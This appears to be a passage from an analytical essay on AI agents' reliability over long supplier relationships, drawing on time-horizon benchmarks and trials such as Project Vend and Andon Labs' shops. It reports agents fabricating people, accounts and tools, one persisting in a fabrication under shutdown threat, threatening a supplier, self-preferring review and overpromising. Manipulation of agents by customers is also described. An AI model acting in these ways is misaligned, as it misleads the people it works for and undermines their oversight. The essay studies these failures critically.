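Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the OpenAI data and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmark horizons are badly misleading. Naam estimates that, at 80% success, the benchmark horizon of comparable models is 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google. Naam also puts the best models' 80% benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours in September 2026, which is 133 times the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 177 times that at Google. These ratios imply real-work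 horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

The OpenAI figure is plausible. If success fell with task length at the same rate as for Opus 4.6, a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks would mean a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 14 minutes. However, Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from another index of AI capability instead of measuring them. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. This could matter a lot, because if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no agent could exceed 80%, even on short ones.

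It is less clear that progress on real work is slow. Under the same assumption about the slope, the rise from 23% to 46% implies that OpenAI's 50% horizon grew almost sixfold in seven months, faster than METR's trend. But Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success between June and October, and the 80% figures matter more to a company that needs dependable agents.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. When people graded the work, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse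 existing ideas, stay with their first attempt and miss the key findings.

Two models that look equal on benchmarks differed by 17 points, so the pump maker has good reason to test candidates on its own past cases. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. The pump maker's agent might therefore approve its own mistakes if asked to review how it handled the late deliveries.

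### Sixty obligations in a row

The pump maker needs far more than a 50% chance that its agent will pay an invoice. Suppose the five-year agreement creates one important obligation each month, and the agent has a 99% chance of meeting each one. If failures are independent, it has a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of meeting all 60. Raising the chance for each obligation to 99.9% raises the overall chance to 94%.

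METR does not publish 99% horizons. To measure them, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the fitted curve to 99% is not an adequate substitute for measurement. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's logistic curve with exponential decay, in which every additional minute of human working time carries the same risk of failure. The two curves gave similar rankings and broadly similar horizons on a set of mathematical programming problems, but they diverge sharply outside the range of the data. The table shows what each would predict for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, if its logistic curve had the same slope as that of Opus 4.6.

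| Prediction | Logistic curve | Exponential decay |
|---|---|---|
| Task length completed 80% of the time | 4 hours | 13 hours |
| Task length completed 99% of the time | 1 minute | 35 minutes |
| Chance of completing a 10,000-hour task | 3.5% | practically zero |

If a monthly payment takes a clerk ten minutes, the model's reliability would be below 99% under the logistic curve and above 99% under exponential decay. The pump maker would learn more by having the agent process a few thousand old invoices and counting the errors.

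Even with a good measurement of the agent's reliability, the pump maker could not tell how likely the relationship is to succeed, partly because the companies can catch and correct errors. If a program compares each payment with the order and stops nine out of ten errors in time, a 1% monthly failure rate falls to 0.1%, and the chance of 60 months without a failure rises from 55% to 94%. This simple check helps as much as making the agent ten times more reliable. The companies can often correct the errors that get through as well, and the three late deliveries in the second year did not end the agreement.

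The check should not simply repeat the agent's work with the same model, because a model tends to fail at the same things each time. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks and always failed on another third.

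This tendency also undermines the 55% figure, which assumes that failures in different months are independent. If one of 100 companies gave its agent the wrong account number for its supplier, that agent would miss every payment and the other 99 would miss none. Average monthly reliability would still be 99%, but 99% of the companies would get through all 60 months without a failure. The faulty agent would also be easy to spot, since its first payment would go astray. A greater concern for the pump maker is a fault that appears only in rare circumstances, such as a misunderstanding about who gets castings in a shortage. Two years of perfect performance would not reveal it. A change of model can then introduce many new errors at once.

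Finally, the foundry responds to what the pump maker's agent does, whereas METR's tasks don't change in response to an agent's mistakes. A missed payment does little harm if the foundry's agent asks what happened, but it can start months of retaliation if that agent rarely forgives. The foundry could also exploit the weaknesses of the pump maker's agent. If that agent never compares deliveries with orders, a dishonest foundry could learn to send 1,950 housings and charge for 2,000. The agent would then fail much more often than it did in tests, because the foundry would keep giving it the task it does worst.

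### From a working week to five working years

A person who works 2,000 hours a year works 10,000 hours over the five-year agreement. Extending the horizon from 40 hours (one working week) to 10,000 hours would be a 250-fold increase, or about eight doublings.

| Time per doubling | Time from 40 to 10,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 29 months |
| 4 months | 32 months |
| A little over 6 months | just over 4 years |

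The slowest pace is roughly the 2019 to 2025 trend that Cotra describes. If the horizon starts at 100 hours, which is Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026, the two faster estimates shorten by about five months. But an agent with a 10,000-hour horizon at 50% success would still fail half the tasks of that length. If its success rate fell with task length as Opus 4.6's does, its 50% horizon would have to grow about tenfold again for it to reach 80% success on those tasks, which would take roughly another year at the faster rates.

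The calculation extends the trend to tasks far longer than those used to measure it. Even Nguyen and Fithian's 30-hour limit seems hard to raise, because people have to complete each task to establish how long it takes, and nobody is going to time several professionals on a five-year task. If difficulty rises faster with human time beyond 30 hours, the length of task that models can complete could double more slowly even if the models improved as quickly as before.

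Cotra gives a reason why progress could be faster than the calculation suggests. A one-hour job such as fixing a bug is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project is fairly easy to divide, and people nearly always divide projects that take years. So an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep a project of any length going. Some agents would plan and assign the work, others would do it, and all would keep careful records. Agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation than people would.

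Cotra expects that dividing a long project into separate tasks probably won't work fully, because people on such projects benefit from a sense of the whole that their task lists don't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people without that sense to carry it out might itself take two months.

Most of the routine jobs in the supply relationship could be divided this way, but the promise about scarce castings is harder to assign. An agent that handles penalties in the second year would mark the late deliveries as resolved, and an agent that handles shortages in the third would have no reason to look through old penalty cases. Each agent would also need to learn of the new manager's change of priorities.

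The pump maker therefore needs somebody to keep track of the few matters that carry over from one year to the next. This work might take a person only an hour a month, so the time it takes is a poor guide to its difficulty. A better test would be to give an agent the first three years of a real company's correspondence, announce a shortage, and see whether the agent claims the castings the company was promised.

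## Agents at work in real markets

A few companies have let agents trade real goods with people who had no script. One of these trials, described in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), was also a controlled experiment. For one week, Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office.

### A week of trading for colleagues

Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what price, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The answers went into the instructions for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled on Slack, a workplace chat service, and closed deals without consulting anyone. They listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total. Afterwards the employees met and exchanged the goods.

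Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel, with the same people. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and nobody learned which until they had answered a survey. Anthropic could therefore compare how different agents did for the same person. For example, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

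In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. Across all four markets, where the average price was about $20, Opus got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These estimates may be somewhat too high, because the agents chose whom to deal with and Opus may have found better opportunities. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or at what price.

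The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a real preference. Even if 70% of people preferred Opus's results, a test with 28 people would detect a significant difference only about half the time.

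The employees could see all four outcomes side by side when they answered, but the pump maker sees only the price its own agent got. If that price is 1% too high, the pump maker overpays by about $20,000 a year on 24,000 housings at $85, and it couldn't tell from its records. It could check for this by having several models negotiate the January price against a simulated foundry.

Project Deal tested little of what makes trust last. Buyers saw the goods at the handover, and Anthropic had guaranteed the exchanges would take place. No agent had to keep a promise months later or face someone it had let down. The participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, the agents' developer, and already had reasons to treat each other well. One asked for a friendly agent because the other traders were coworkers.

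The closest the agents came to a lasting promise was arranging a free day with an employee's dog, which the people later honoured. In that conversation, one agent made up a detail about moving into a new home. This did no harm in a week-long market, but over five years such false details would accumulate in the other side's records.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports on an agent called Claudius that ran a small shop in the same office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The first phase ran for about a month in spring 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 3.7, according to Futurism. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers. Staff from Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, restocked the shelves.

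Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account it had invented. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the employee discount, it announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

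Claudius's emails to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which played the shop's wholesaler without telling Claudius. Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The pump maker's agent could do similar damage by accusing the foundry of breaking a promise that the foundry never made.

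Anthropic's *Project Vend* follow-up (December 2025) describes the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius got a web browser, reminders, a stock list that showed what each item had cost, and a system for tracking customers, suppliers and orders. It could also collect payment before ordering anything. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

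Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Claudius then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, but both were more realistic. The same habit would help in a long relationship, because an agent that checks first makes fewer promises it can't keep.

Claudius also got a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

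Both agents remained too eager to agree. An employee asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price set in advance, and Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. A 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions, and the agents dropped the plan only after another employee told them about the ban. An agent that agreed this readily to a five-year price formula could cost its principal far more. Anthropic also handed the shop to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

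### Promises and inventions at seven vending machines

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Its *Safety Report* (2025) puts the machines' total sales at more than $14,000. No agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff intervened regularly.

One agent offered $50 of store credit for $1 and sold a customer $50,000 of it for $1,000. It then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. During the same promotion, it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. When a customer asked whether the business could afford this, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled orders. It had tried to please customers by making promises it could not keep. The foundry's agent could do the same by promising first claim on scarce castings to every customer who asked.

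Andon Labs found it hard to tell deception from forgetfulness. Agents sometimes gave customers false information about their orders, and they usually apologised and corrected themselves when challenged. But an agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts. When asked for details, it invented a name for the tool and a full list of settings. It didn't admit making these up even when Andon Labs threatened to shut it down.

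Asking more questions may therefore fail to expose a false story. The pump maker's agent could ask the foundry's agent ten questions about the broken furnace and get ten answers that are detailed and consistent but false. A repair invoice from another company would be better evidence.

### A boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two businesses to the public. One of them, a San Francisco boutique called Andon Market, opened on April 10 (The Star, *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, 2026). Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit (Stan, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, 2026). Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

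In August Luna recommended dismissing a worwho had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It had issued warnings and arranged training, but it considered dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The policy was still in Luna's records, just as the foundry's promise about castings would still be in the pump maker's email archive.

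Luna also deals with suppliers. In *On Running a Real Business*, an early Andon Market post, it wrote that it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards and arranged to sell art on consignment. A shop selling on consignment usually pays the artist only after a work sells, so the artist has to trust the shop. A second batch from those artists would be better evidence of a working relationship than the shop's bank balance.

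The café in Stockholm opened in mid-April under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first weeks, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that a barista found the pay good, but that Mona sent messages at night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for supplies himself. Even small lapses like these wear down a working relationship.

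The table gives the latest published result for each business.

| Business | Model | Period | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office shop, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About a month in spring 2025 | Lost money |
| Anthropic's office shop, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Results to December 2025 | Few weeks with a loss |
| Andon Labs' seven office machines | Six different models | Results to August 2025 | No meaningful profit |
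| Andon Market | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Since April 2026 | $60,000 of $100,000 left in September |
| Stockholm café | Google's Gemini | Since April 2026 | Fewer than ten purchases on most days by November |

Curiosity probably drove much of the café's early trade. Nova News reported 50 to 80 customers a day soon after the opening, and AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026) reported more than $5,700 in early sales. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the cost of running the model equalled or exceeded the café's revenue on many days.

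### Companies that negotiate with suppliers through AI

The corporate negotiators at Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone are closer to the pump maker's case, but much less is on record about how their deals turned out. An MIT Sloan press release about its negotiation competition mentions the three companies as background, without giving start dates, contract types, approval rules or renewal rates. Walmart's deals are small tail-spend contracts, and Lio says it lets agents settle only small purchases on their own. These accounts establish that companies use AI negotiators, but not that suppliers are satisfied or come back.

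Savings at signing would not settle the matter either, though they are an obvious figure for a vendor to advertise. Suppose the pump maker's agent negotiates the price of a housing down by 3%, from $85 to $82.45, which saves about $61,000 a year. If the foundry resents the deal and serves the pump maker last during a shortage, two months without housings, each worth $100 to the pump maker, would cost it about $70,000. Renewal rates would be more informative, although a supplier with few other customers may renew even when it is unhappy.

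A large buyer could find out by randomly assigning renewals to agents or people and tracking deliveries, disputes and further renewals for several years. If 80% of suppliers renew after dealing with people, the buyer would need about 1,100 suppliers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop to 75% with agents. This test is feasible for a company with thousands of small contracts, but not for the pump maker with its one foundry.

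### Why real businesses are hard to learn from

Real customers raise issues that the designers of a simulated shop would be unlikely to include, such as the law on onion contracts or a proposal to pay for store credit with the same credit. At Andon Labs' machines, people typically tried to trick the agents several times a day. This makes the machines a good test of resistance to manipulation, but a supplier with a business to protect would probably behave better than these customers.

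The drawback of these trials is that they don't show how the same business would have done with a different setup or a person in charge. Between the two phases of Project Vend, Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions, and added a manager. Its employees also grew tired of asking for discounts. Any of these changes could explain the better results in the second phase. A person might also have lost money running a shop in Andon Market's premises. A less expensive test would be for Anthropic to run its two San Francisco machines on different models and swap the models every month.

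People also step in, often more than the publicity suggests. Anthropic writes that its agents needed a great deal of human support, including rescue from awkward situations with customers, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the premise as letting an agent run a business "with no human input". A clerk at Andon Market said, "It's almost like I'm running the store" (IEEE Spectrum, quoted by Slashdot). Supervision is normal and desirable for the pump maker, but without a count of the interventions, it cannot tell how much its own agent would need.

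Finally, the businesses' owners and the press choose what to publish. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in Andon Market except as marketing for Andon Labs. The company has since begun to offer others the software that runs its businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the attention. Even so, the published anecdotes may well exaggerate the agents' failures, because exploding eggs make a better story than a month of correct orders.

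### What a record of one relationship would need

None of these accounts follows the same agent and the same counterpart for a year. Claudius comes closest. The machine in Anthropic's office had been running for roughly a year by June 2026, according to Lichtenberg, but Anthropic has published totals and anecdotes rather than the history of Claudius's dealings with any one customer or supplier. Claudius also changed models at least twice. Because developers retire models after about a year, "the same agent" would have to mean the same records and principal, whatever the model.

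A useful record would contain the following data.

| Data | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| Every promise by either side, with its wording, its date and the person or model that made it | Did later models find the promise and read it in the same way? |
| Market prices and rival offers when each promise fell due | Would breaking it have paid? |
| Every human intervention, and what the agent had been about to do | How much of the good conduct came from supervisors? |
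| Dates of changes in models, instructions and staff | Did the agent's conduct change at the same time? |
| The counterpart's own records and its opinion of the agent | Did it stay out of trust or for lack of alternatives? |
| Similar relationships run by people, including those that ended early | Would a person have done better? |

Even from a complete record of one relationship, a researcher could learn little about how the agent behaves under temptation, because serious temptations are rare. Suppose each relationship has one month a year in which the agent would clearly gain by breaking a promise. To be 95% confident that agents keep their promises in at least 90% of such months, a researcher would need to observe 29 of them without a breach, which would take a year of observing 29 similar relationships. The pump maker's five-year agreement would supply only five such months.
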